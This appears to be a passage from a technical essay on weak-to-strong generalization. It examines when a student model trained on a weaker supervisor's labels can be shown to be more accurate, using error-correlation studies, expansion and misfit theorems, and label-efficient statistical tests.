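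To raise the lower end, a developer needs a reason to think that the student repeats *few* of the supervisor's errors. Obradović mentions the opposite assumption, a tendency to correctly disagree, which means that the student corrects at least as many errors as it repeats. On two-answer questions, the student's accuracy is then at least 1 − *d*. In Case A, its accuracy would be exactly 0.90. In Case B, it would be between 0.75 and 0.95, which still does not settle whether the student is better than the supervisor. Obradović cites earlier work warning that the errors of two tests are generally not expected to overlap less than they would by chance.

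Error independence means that the student's and supervisor's errors overlap exactly as much as they would by chance. It can certify the student in Case B only because it rules out more overlap than that. A cautious developer who rules out only less overlap is assuming positive error dependence, and can no longer rule out a student accuracy of 0.55.

### Three measurements that are easy to confuse

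Several research teams have measured how alike the errors of language models are, but they have measured different things:

| What researchers measure | Questions they look at | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| How often two wrong answers match | Those both models get wrong | The independence formula for three or more answers |
| Whether the models are wrong on the same questions | All questions | Error independence and positive error dependence |
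| How many of the supervisor's errors a trained student repeats | Those the supervisor gets wrong | The tendency to wrongly agree |

Two models can score high on one of these measures and low on the other: how often they fail the same questions, and how often their answers match when both are wrong. On two-answer questions, their answers always match when both are wrong, even if their errors are unrelated. On a free-form test, they could fail exactly the same questions and never give the same wrong answer. If neither model has learned from the other, neither measure shows how training on a supervisor's labels affects a student.

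### How often wrong answers match

With three or more possible answers, error independence no longer determines the student's accuracy, because two wrong answers may or may not agree. Let ρ be the chance that they match when both models are wrong. The rate of agreement is then

1 − *d* = *as* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)ρ

and the student's accuracy is

*s* = (1 − *d* − (1 − *a*)ρ) / (*a* − (1 − *a*)ρ)

With two possible answers, ρ is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. In Case B, ρ hardly matters because the student and supervisor are rarely both wrong. The student's accuracy is 0.917 if their wrong answers always match and 0.938 if they never do. Case A remains impossible for every value of ρ.

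ρ matters far more when the supervisor is weak. In the earlier example, the supervisor is right on 400 of 1,000 four-option questions and the student disagrees with it on 700. If their wrong answers never match, the student's accuracy is 0.75. If they match a third of the time, as they would if both models picked at random among the three wrong options, the accuracy is 0.50. If they match half the time, it is zero. If they match 60% of the time, no accuracy fits the observed 30% agreement, because a student that was always wrong would agree with the supervisor on 36% of questions and a perfect one would agree on 40%.

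Real models do match about that often. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 14,042, with four options |
| Wrong answers that match, on average | 42% | 60% |
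| Expected from random picks among wrong options | 13% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face gave matching wrong answers more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. The rate was higher for models from the same company and for models known to share an underlying architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

Wrong answers can easily match more often than the random rate, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and models tend to favour certain answer positions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore compared GPT-4.1 and a Claude model with a baseline that kept each model's usual mix of wrong answers. With only 46 questions, its result was not statistically significant.

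Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used more data, with 38 models, ten benchmarks and five answers from each model to each question. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one of them was wrong, and adjusted for each model's error rate and for how popular each question's wrong answers were among the other models. The average excess was about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. It was 0.09 for the pairs whose free-form writing had the least structure in common, so choosing an unlike pair reduces the overlap but does not bring it down to chance. Tieman and Markou point out that their measure combines failing together with choosing the same wrong answer, so ρ can't be calculated from it alone.

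In the formula, an 80% match between wrong answers affects the disagreement rate in the same way whether a tempting option or shared training data caused it. But the cause matters when a developer borrows ρ from another benchmark, whose wrong options may be more or less tempting. A faulty answer key could also inflate ρ, because two models that both give the right answer would then count as making the same mistake.

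### Whether models fail on the same questions

The 60% figure for Helm covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not test whether their errors are independent. Kim and colleagues also report how often models agree overall and how often they give the same wrong answer when at least one errs. These averages imply that both models in a typical pair were wrong on about 16% of Helm questions. The share would be about 8% if errors were independent, given the models' average accuracy of about 71%. The calculation is rough because it treats all the pairs as one average pair, but the gap is large.

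Other researchers report an error correlation, φ. To compute it, they mark each model's answers 1 for wrong and 0 for right and take the ordinary correlation between the two columns. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models are wrong on exactly the same questions. On two-answer questions it fits into the equation for the disagreement rate:

*d* = *a* + *s* − 2*as* − 2φ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*s*(1 − *s*))

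In Case B, the student's accuracy falls quickly as the correlation rises:

| Error correlation (φ) | Student accuracy in Case B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 |

The student matches its supervisor when φ is about 0.22. Below that it is better, and above that it is worse.

Published correlations fall on both sides of this value. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language models used as judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In two datasets, the task was to identify how one sentence relates to another, with three possible answers, and the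 average correlations were 0.39 and 0.35. In the third, the task was to choose which of two explanations fits a story better, and the average was 0.33. With a correlation of 0.33, a student in Case B would be 72% accurate, not the 92% that independence implies.

φ varied widely between individual pairs, from 0.16 to 0.60 in the first of Kohli's datasets, so an average is a poor guide to any particular supervisor and student. If φ were 0.16, the student in Case B would be 84% accurate. A φ of 0.60 is impossible in Case B, given the supervisor's accuracy and the disagreement rate.

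Kohli also checked whether the models fail together simply because some questions are hard. He measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each question, then shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty. In the first dataset, this reduced the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06. So the questions that people find hard explain little of the overlap, although models may find different questions hard. The labels treated as true are the annotators' majority answers, and a third of the questions came from the group on which people disagreed most. If the annotators split almost evenly on a question and all nine models choose the minority answer, the models are counted as wrong together, even if their answer is reasonable.

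*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a much higher figure for forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This figure can't go into the equation above because each error is the distance between a predicted probability and the outcome. Unexpected events also make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, which can raise the correlation.

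The overlap seems to grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a similarity score that subtracts the agreement expected under independence. The expected agreement comes from the many-answer formula above, with ρ set to the rate for random picks among the wrong options and with the models' probabilities in place of their final answers. A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models with their accuracies would. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The score rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

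This evidence counts heavily against error independence and favours positive error dependence. But nearly all of it comes from models that did not learn from each other's answers. A student trained on its supervisor's labels has a further reason to repeat the supervisor's errors.

### How much a trained student copies

In 2023, Burns and colleagues worried that students would copy their supervisors, because the simplest way for a student to fit its supervisor's labels is to learn to predict the supervisor's answers. They found that with ordinary training, students often agreed with their supervisors at a rate noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. The disagreement rate was therefore below the supervisor's error rate, as in Case A. On their two-answer language tasks, a disagreement rate this low is enough to rule out error independence for any supervisor that is right more than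 half the time.

On questions the supervisor got wrong, however, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn its mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that models may find it hard to learn the errors of smaller models. They warn that this may not carry over to human supervisors, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Their students had not practised predicting weaker models, so the experiments may understate how much of a problem copying supervisors' errors will be.

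The 12 supervisor-student pairs in the similarity study provide a more direct measure, because the researchers also trained the larger models on true labels. The averages over the two-answer tasks imply roughly the following:

| | Larger model trained on true labels | Larger model trained on supervisor's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Supervisor's errors corrected | 48% | 35% |
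| Supervisor's errors repeated | 52% | 65% |
| Error correlation with supervisor | about 0.57 | about 0.64 |

Learning from the supervisors' labels raised the share of repeated errors from about 52% to about 65%, so most of the overlap existed without any copying. The correlations are higher than for the judges partly because they were calculated across pooled tasks, some of which were hard for both models. On average, the students tended to wrongly agree with their supervisors but were still more accurate than them. Both can be true only when the disagreement rate is below the supervisor's error rate, as it was here.

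In the same experiments, students gained more from training on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisors beforehand. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy between supervisors and students. A student whose errors differ from its supervisor's therefore seems to have more to gain, but the similarity measure requires true labels.

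Students also copy their teachers' mistakes outside language tasks. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) trained classifiers to identify sprays of particles from physics experiments, with and without a teacher model. In all 30 pairs of teacher and student, the student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. The teacher usually helped overall, because learning from it removed many more mistakes than it added. But where the student would have done better than the teacher if trained alone, learning from the teacher pulled it towards the teacher's mistakes. A student that is more capable than its supervisor is in this position.

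Planting an error in the supervisor makes it easier to tell whether a student copied a mistake or made it because the question was hard. In one experiment in *ErrOPD* (2026), researchers trained a teacher to cut lists short, which it did on 48% of test samples. Its students did so on about 25% when trained with one common objective. According to *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student that has overtaken its supervisor also drifts slowly back towards the supervisor's error rate if training goes on too long. Two students with the same supervisor may therefore repeat very different shares of its errors.

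### When the tendency to wrongly agree fails

Kim and colleagues also tested how well one model's answers can replace the correct answers when measuring another model's accuracy. They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and counted another model's answer as right if it matched the judge's. This method tended to overrate models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, and to underrate more accurate ones.

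These results bear directly on the tendency to wrongly agree, because the judge's score exceeds the model's true accuracy by the share of questions on which the model repeats the judge's error, minus the share on which it corrects it:

(1 − *d*) − *s* = (1 − *a* − *c* − *m*) − *c*

The judge overrates a model exactly when the model repeats more of the judge's errors than it corrects. In the experiments, the tendency to wrongly agree was generally present in less accurate models and absent in more accurate ones. For models that have not learned from the judge, assuming this tendency is therefore close to assuming that the student is worse than the judge.

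A student trained on the supervisor's labels can keep the tendency even when it is more accurate than the supervisor, as the averages for the 12 pairs show. Better training can remove it. Burns and colleagues added a training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. Students then copied fewer errors, and in a few of the most successful settings their agreement with the supervisor fell below their accuracy. By the identity above, those students corrected more of the supervisor's errors than they repeated.

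A developer who assumed in those settings that the student tends to repeat the supervisor's errors would have underestimated the student's accuracy. If the disagreement rate was also above the supervisor's error rate, the developer would have concluded that the student was worse than the supervisor. In Case B, that conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that the student corrects at most 100 of the supervisor's 200 errors. If the student corrects 126 or more, it is better than the supervisor.

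Case A looks more like the trained students, but knowing the error correlation would hardly help in that case. Every student accuracy between 0.70 and 0.90 implies a correlation between 0.66 and 0.76. The student is more accurate than its supervisor if the correlation is below about 0.69 and less accurate if it is above, so a developer would have to know the correlation to within a few hundredths to tell which is more accurate.

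## Assumptions about how the student learns from the supervisor's labels

To show that a student has surpassed its supervisor, a developer needs a reason to believe that the student repeats few of the supervisor's errors. The way the student learned might provide that reason. For example, the student might be unable to learn the supervisor's mistakes without also getting similar questions wrong, or unable to represent those mistakes at all. Several theories formalize these ideas and give better guarantees than *a* and *d* alone can, but the guarantees depend on assumptions about the data, the student and the training that a developer would have to defend.

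### Similar questions and consistent answers

Lang and colleagues begin with students that treat similar questions alike. Their rule labelled film reviews by whether "incredible" or "horrible" appeared more often, so it mislabelled a complaint that watching the film was "an incredible burden". Replacing "incredible" with "horrible" keeps the meaning, and the rule labels the new version correctly. A student that also labels the new version correctly, and gives both versions the same label, will correct the rule's mistake on the original.

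The neighbourhood of a question is the set of questions that count as similar to it, such as all its fluent paraphrases. A student is robust at a question if it gives the same answer to every question in the neighbourhood. The data satisfy expansion if the questions the supervisor gets right have many neighbours among the questions it gets wrong. If a group of questions makes up a share *p* of the supervisor's right answers, its neighbours must make up more than κ*p* of the supervisor's errors, for some fixed κ between 0 and 1.

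The theorem covers one true class at a time, for example all reviews that are really negative, so *a*, *d* and *s* are rates within that class. The proof starts from the questions that the supervisor and the student both get right. By expansion, the neighbours of these questions include a good share of the supervisor's errors. A robust student gives those neighbours the same answer, and because they belong to the same class, that answer is right. If the student is robust everywhere, it follows that

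*c* / (1 − *a*) ≥ κ(*a* − *n*) / *a*

The left side is the fraction of the supervisor's errors that the student corrects, and the fraction on the right is the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student keeps. Expansion therefore sets a minimum on the fraction of errors corrected, which raises the lower bound on the student's accuracy.

In the main text of their paper, Lang and colleagues state the result as a limit on the student's error:

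1 − *s* ≤ *d* + (1 − *a*)(1 − 1.5κ) + *t*

The last term, *t*, is 2(1 − *a*)/(2*a* − 1) times the share of questions on which the student is not robust. The triangle inequality bounds the student's error rate by *d* + (1 − *a*). Expansion reduces the contribution of the supervisor's error rate, 1 − *a*, to the bound and makes it negative once κ exceeds two thirds.

The theorem has three conditions. The supervisor must be right on more than half of the class. The student may disagree with the supervisor, or fail to be robust, on at most a share (*a* + 3κ(1 − *a*))/4 of the class. Expansion must hold for every group that could be the robust right answers of a student produced by the training method, except groups below a minimum size. That minimum must be less than ¾(2*a* − 1) of the supervisor's right answers.

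A tighter version in the paper's appendix reduces, for a fully robust student, to the floor on corrections above. Here is what it implies for the two worked cases, supposing that *a*, *d* and κ are the same in both true classes:

| κ | Lowest student accuracy, Case A | Lowest student accuracy, Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | impossible | 0.80 |
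| 1 | impossible | 0.92 |

The student is certain to be more accurate than its supervisor if κ is above about 0.27 in Case A or 0.74 in Case B. In Case A, κ cannot exceed 0.5, because with 100 disagreements the student can correct at most half of the supervisor's 200 errors. In Case B, the lower limit on the student's accuracy at κ = 1 equals the accuracy that error independence implies.

In the film-review experiment, the student was a linear classifier that worked from a pretrained text model's representation of each review. The table gives error rates within each true class:

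| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error rate | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Disagreement rate | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Measured κ | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student error that *a* and *d* allow | 0.01 to 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.62 |
| Upper limit with expansion | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's actual error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, the limit on the student's error rate is less than half the rule's error rate, which would prove the student better. For positive reviews, the limit is above the rule's error rate, and the student was in fact slightly worse. About two thirds of the reviews that the rule could label were negative, so the overall limit is roughly 16%, compared with 18% for the rule. These limits come from the tighter version of the theorem; the simpler version would give 9% for negative reviews. The disagreement rates and actual errors are the worst of five training runs.

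A developer without true labels could not have calculated any of this. Even the disagreement rate within a class requires knowing which reviews are in that class. To measure κ, the researchers also had to know which reviews the rule had mislabelled. They had language models rewrite these reviews so that the rule would label them correctly, and used a classifier trained on true labels to check that the rewritten reviews stayed in the same class.

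The measured κ may also be too high. The theorem requires the worst case over every student that the training method could produce, and the researchers approximated it with five students. They also left out the term for questions on which the student is not robust. If such questions made up 10% of the negative reviews, the limit would rise from 0.05 to about 0.07. The rule labelled only 6% of all reviews, so the other 94% had no supervisor's label for the student to correct.

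The choice of student matters as much as the data. Lang and colleagues trained a second, word-counting student on the same labels, and its accuracy matched the rule's in both classes. A student that relies on the words "horrible" and "incredible" changes its answer when one replaces the other, so it is not robust and corrects none of the rule's errors.

### When disagreement can only bring the student closer to the truth

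Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a simpler guarantee for students that predict numbers, such as a physical property of a molecule. They measure error as the average squared difference between a prediction and the truth. Their measure of disagreement, called misfit, is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. Under their conditions,

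student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

So the more the student disagrees with its supervisor, the better it must be.

The student's class is the set of all prediction rules that training could produce. This class must be convex, meaning that if it contains two rules, it also contains every weighted average of them. The class is convex if, for example, developers train only the last linear layer of a network and leave the rest fixed. The class must also contain the true rule, and training must find the rule in the class that is closest to the supervisor's predictions.

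The proof treats each set of predictions as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their predictions. The student's class is a convex region that contains the truth, and the student is the point in it nearest to the supervisor. In the triangle formed by the supervisor, the student and the truth, the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from the student towards the truth would stay inside the convex region and end closer to the supervisor, so the student would not be the nearest point. By the law of cosines, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above.

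Suppose the student must give the same number for two questions. The supervisor answers 3 and 0, so the student learns to answer 1.5, and the misfit is 2.25. If the truth is 1 for both questions, the supervisor's error is 2.5 and the student's is 0.25, an improvement exactly equal to the misfit. But if the truth is 3 and 0, the supervisor's error is 0 and the student's is 2.25. The predictions are the same in both cases, so only the premise that the truth lies in the student's class rules out the second.

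The inequality closely parallels error containment, under which *s* = *a* + *d* on two-answer questions. If the answers are written as 1 and 0, the average squared difference between two sets of answers is the share of questions on which they differ. The misfit is therefore *d*, and the inequality becomes 1 − *s* ≤ (1 − *a*) − *d*, or *s* ≥ *a* + *d*. Since *s* cannot exceed *a* + *d*, it must equal *a* + *d*. Charikar and colleagues write that in their setting any misfit is "in the correct direction", much as every disagreement is a correction under error containment.

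However, the theorem requires a convex class of rules, so it does not apply to yes-or-no answers. The average of a yes and a no is neither, so a class of yes-or-no rules is convex only if it has one member. A class of predicted probabilities can be convex, but a lower squared error does not guarantee more right answers. Suppose the supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 on each of two questions, and the student gives it 0.75 on one and 0.45 on the other. The average squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.18, in line with the theorem, but the number of right answers falls from two to one.

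In simulations, the student's improvement almost exactly equalled the misfit. The match was worse on real data. Charikar and colleagues trained a large model to predict properties of molecules from the labels of each of eight smaller models, on three datasets. In all 24 combinations, the student's average error was higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit. In one case this formula gave −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, and the actual error was 1.39. The formula was better at ranking students. On two of the three datasets, the student with the lowest value performed best.

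Misfit can also measure a loss in accuracy. When the researchers had the worse network learn from the better one, the student's error rose by about as much as the misfit. The same happened in the usual arrangement, with the smaller network supervising the larger, when both had little data for their initial training. The larger network then represented the data less well and did worse than its supervisor. A developer who assumed the larger network was stronger would have mistaken this loss for a gain.

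### Weaker conditions and what they cost

In practice, the student's class of rules rarely contains the exact truth. Let *R* be the squared error of the best rule in that class. A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues allows *R* to be above zero, but it adds terms that grow with the square root of *R*. If *R* is 0.01 and the supervisor's error is 0.25, the terms in their proof come to at least 0.12, nearly half of the supervisor's error. Training on a limited number of labels adds further terms, and halving those takes 16 times as many labels.

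*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification using Bregman divergences, a family of measures of how far one prediction is from another. The family includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is closely related to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. The same geometric argument works for the whole family, but KL divergence depends on the order of the two predictions. To get the guarantee, developers have to train with the student's and supervisor's predictions in the reverse of the usual order.

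Convexity is also harder to ensure in classification. Even if developers train only the last layer, converting its output into probabilities makes the class non-convex. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted mixture of *k* last layers. The guarantee then holds up to a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k* and grows with the square root of the number of possible answers.

They tested this with GPT-2 as the supervisor and larger GPT-2 models as students, using mixtures of 100 layers. On all four language datasets the students had a lower loss than the supervisor, and larger students had a greater misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the improvement. One significant reason was that the truth lay outside the students' class, since the students still had a substantial loss after training on true labels. When they measured losses against the best student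 trained on true labels instead of the truth, the improvement followed the misfit more closely. They stress that their theorem guarantees nothing about accuracy.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, need neither a convex class nor one that contains the truth. They average over the randomness of training. If someone trained the supervisor and the student many times, different supervisors could have led to the same student. The average prediction of those supervisors is what they call the posterior mean teacher. Let δ be the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the student's predictions and this average. For squared error, their result is

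student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + 2δ√(student's error)

where the errors and the misfit are averages over training runs. The last term is small if the student has picked up what its possible supervisors have in common and ignored the quirks of the one it happened to have. Solving for the student's error shows that the student is certain to be better on average under two conditions: δ must be less than the square root of the supervisor's error, and the misfit must exceed 2δ times that square root.

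The theorem adds something only when there is real doubt, given the student, about which supervisor trained it. If only one supervisor could have produced the student, as when the supervisor is fixed, the posterior mean teacher is that supervisor and δ² equals the misfit. The inequality then reduces to the triangle inequality for root-mean-square errors.

Xu and colleagues prove that δ can vanish in a simplified linear model with a very large student and fewer training examples than input dimensions. If there are half as many examples as dimensions, the student misses half of the random variation in its supervisor's predictions, which lowers its error by that amount. But in this model, the part of the predictions that all possible supervisors share shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows. Nearly everything the student could learn from its supervisor is then noise, so learning less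 of it unsurprisingly helps.

In experiments closer to current practice, they fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Qwen models. They could not compute the posterior mean teacher, so they averaged the labels of several supervisors instead. Students trained on the averaged labels had a lower loss than students trained on one supervisor's labels, and the gap was smaller for larger students. This fits the theory, but a developer cannot use it to work out how large δ is for a particular student.

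### Identical data, opposite results

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly what unlabelled data leave undetermined. Define the gain as the supervisor's squared error minus the student's. Expanding the squares gives

gain = (average of supervisor² − average of student²) − 2 × average of truth × (supervisor − student)

where "supervisor" and "student" stand for their predictions on each question. An observer can calculate the part in the first brackets. The rest contains the truth.

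The situation is worse on two-answer questions. If the answers are +1 and −1, every square is 1, so the observable part of the gain is zero and the whole gain comes from the unknown product, which carries the same information as *c* − *n*.

Li and Cai give an example in which the unknown part decides the result. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be three independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor predicts 2*x* + *y* + *z*. The student can use only *x* and *y*, so its closest fit to the supervisor is 2*x* + *y*. The truth could be either of two things:

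| | Truth is ½*x* + *z* | Truth is −½*x* − *z* |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

The observable part of the gain is 6 − 5 = 1 in both worlds. The unknown part is −2 in the first world, where the supervisor is right about *z* and the student loses by dropping it. It is +2 in the second world, where the supervisor has *z* backwards. All predictions are the same in both worlds, and Li and Cai prove that without true labels, any method of deciding whether the student is better must be wrong at least half the time in one of them, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

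An observer who knew the supervisor's error could tell these two worlds apart, but not every pair of worlds. If the supervisor and student stay the same and the truth is either *y* + *z* or 2*x* + *y* − *z*, the supervisor's error is 4 in both worlds, while the student's is 5 in the first and 1 in the second. The gain is again −1 or 3. As with *a* and *d*, knowing how wrong the supervisor is and how much the student disagrees with it does not determine which of them is better.

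The truth in all these worlds depends on *z*, which the student cannot use, so the theorem of Charikar and colleagues does not apply. Li and Cai also show what happens if the developer can at least limit how much of the truth is out of reach. For a student that finds the closest fit in a linear class, and with *R* as before, the gain lies between

misfit − 2√(*R* × misfit) and misfit + 2√(*R* × misfit)

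This interval is sharp if the only other information is that the class's best error is at most *R*. When *R* = 0, the gain equals the misfit. In the example, *R* and the misfit are both 1, so the interval runs from −1 to 3, and the two worlds are at its ends. The student is certain to be better than the supervisor only if the misfit is more than four times *R*. Like a limit on new errors, a limit on *R* has to come from information other than the predictions.

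### What known training rules and true labels add

A developer may know how the supervisor learned. Suppose the supervisor predicts 2*x* + *z*, the best linear fit to the truth based on *x* and *z* alone. If the truth is a linear combination of the three coin flips, it must be 2*x* + *z* + *by* for some unknown *b*. A student that can use *x* and *y* learns to predict 2*x*. Because it drops *z*, which is part of the truth, its error is exactly 1 higher than the supervisor's, whatever *b* is. The developer can work this out without any true labels.

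It doesn't always work. Suppose another student can use only the sum *x* + *y*. Its closest fit to the supervisor is *x* + *y*, and its gain is 2*b* − 3, so it is better than the supervisor only if *b* is above 1.5. A developer can't determine *b* from the supervisor's predictions. Because the student learns from the sum, its predictions depend on *y*, which the supervisor could not use. Li and Cai call this leakage. For common linear training rules, they prove that a developer can determine the gain of every student trained on these supervisors, or on weighted mixtures of them, if and only if there is no leakage.

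A developer with true labels can estimate the unknown product directly by multiplying each label by the difference between the supervisor's and student's predictions and averaging the results. In the first pair of worlds, a single exact label is enough to tell the two worlds apart, because the difference between the predictions is *z*, and *z* times the true label is 0.5 or 1.5 in the first world and −0.5 or −1.5 in the second.

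The developer needs more labels if they are noisy, and detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many. In simulations by Li and Cai, about 100 labels were enough to get the direction of every gain right 90% of the time when all the students differed from their supervisors in the same way. When the differences were unrelated, the number needed rose from 175 for two supervisors to 749 for 256 supervisors. The simulations used squared error and a linear student, so these figures don't show how many labels a language model would need.

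### Which premises fit a large fine-tuned model

Here is how the main premises apply to a large model when developers fine-tune all its weights:

| Premise | How a developer could check it | Large fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| The student answers paraphrases consistently | Without true labels, by asking in different words | Plausible on many questions |
| The supervisor's right answers have enough neighbours among its errors (expansion) | With true labels | Unknown |
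| The student's class is convex | From the model's design | False |
| Training finds the closest fit to the supervisor | Only in part, from how well the student fits new supervisor labels | Idealized |
| The truth is in the student's class | With true labels, by training on them and measuring the remaining error | At best approximately true |
| The student matches the posterior mean teacher | Not directly, though several supervisors give a rough stand-in | Unknown |
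| The supervisor followed a known linear training rule | From records of its training, not from its answers | Idealized |

The student's consistency is the easiest assumption to check, but without expansion it gives no lower bound on how many of the supervisor's errors the student corrects. For example, a student that calls every review negative is perfectly consistent.

Expansion was plausible in the film-review experiment because the rule's mistakes depended on single words, which a paraphrase can replace. But a human supervisor who half understands chemistry may misunderstand a principle, and would then probably get every paraphrase of a question about that principle wrong. Those errors would have no neighbours that the supervisor answers correctly, and κ may be close to zero. Broadening the definition of similarity, for example to include all questions that apply the same principle, would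 not help if the supervisor gets all of them wrong.

The closest-fit premise causes a different problem for large models. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that if the student's class contains the supervisor's own predictions, the closest fit is a perfect copy and the misfit is zero. A model with far more capacity than its supervisor may well be able to copy it. If it still disagrees with the supervisor, the reason may be that training stopped early, that there were too few labels, or that developers added an objective to discourage copying. Each of these may be a good reason to expect the student to correct the supervisor's errors, but in each case the student is not the closest fit in its class, so the geometric proof does not apply.

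The premise that the truth is within reach is more plausible for more capable students, because they should have a smaller *R*. But measuring *R* requires true labels for the questions of interest, and a developer who has those can measure the student's accuracy directly. For questions that nobody can answer yet, a developer can only infer that *R* is small by extrapolating from easier questions.

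## Checking an assumption on questions with known answers

Every assumption so far concerns cells that a developer can't see without true labels. But usually some questions have known answers, or an expert can find the answers at some cost. A developer needs few of these answers to compare a student with its supervisor, because only the questions on which the two disagree affect the comparison.

### One missing number

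Let *w* be the win share, the fraction of disagreements on which the student is right. On two-answer questions exactly one of the two is right in every disagreement, so *c* = *wd* and *n* = (1 − *w*)*d*. Putting these into *s* = *a* + *c* − *n* gives

*s* − *a* = *d*(2*w* − 1)

The student is more accurate than its supervisor exactly when it wins more than half of the disagreements. A win share of 0.6 puts it 2 points ahead in Case A and 5 points ahead in Case B. Since *a* does not appear on the right-hand side, an error in estimating the supervisor's accuracy doesn't affect this comparison, but it shifts the estimate of the student's accuracy by the full amount of the error.

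The earlier assumptions all restrict the win share, so labelled disagreements can test them:

| Assumption (two answers) | Win share in Case A | Win share in Case B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.80 |
| Error containment | 1 | impossible |
| Error independence | impossible | 0.73 |
| Positive error dependence | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.73 |
| Tendency to wrongly agree | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.40 |

For the 12 supervisor-student pairs in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the averages imply a win share of about 0.65.

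With three or more possible answers, the student and supervisor can disagree and both be wrong, so the general form of the comparison applies, *s* − *a* = *c* − *n*. An expert then has to record whether the student, the supervisor or neither is right. If the student is right in 40% of the disagreements and the supervisor in 30%, the student is more accurate, even though its win share is below one half.

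### How many labels it takes

Statisticians have a standard test for this comparison, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It ignores the questions that both got right or both got wrong and asks whether corrections and new errors are equally common. If the labels show *C* corrections and *N* new errors, the test statistic is

(*C* − *N*)² / (*C* + *N*)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the student in Case A wins 60 of the 100 disagreements, the statistic is 20²/100 = 4, which just passes. The exact version of the test uses the probability that fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly. For a 60 to 40 split, that probability is 5.7%, so the result just fails.

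To plan the number of labels, set the 95% margin of error equal to the distance between the win share and one half. For *k* labelled disagreements this gives

*k* = 1.96² × *w*(1 − *w*) / (*w* − 0.5)²

For a win share of 0.6, *k* is about 92. When *d* = 0.10, a developer who draws questions from the whole test needs to label about 920, because the student and supervisor disagree on only one question in ten.

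| True win share | Labels, disagreements only | Labels, all questions (*d* = 0.10) | Disagreement labels for an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 380 | 3,800 | 780 |
| 0.60 | 92 | 920 | 194 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 200 | 47 |

The last column matters because, with 92 labels, the win share in the sample will fall below 0.6 about half the time, and the result will then be inconclusive.

These figures apply to conclusions about a large pool of similar questions. Case A has only 100 disagreements, so labelling all of them would settle the comparison on those 1,000 questions with no sampling error. Labelling about 48 of them at random would give the same margin of error as labelling 92 from a large pool. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that their method's guarantees cover only the batch of items evaluated. They compared 3,200 pairs of classifiers on batches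 of 500 items. The pairs disagreed on about 55 items on average, and labelling those items is enough to rank the two classifiers by accuracy. Ranking them by F1 took about 121 labels, even with the most efficient of the three labelling orders they tried.

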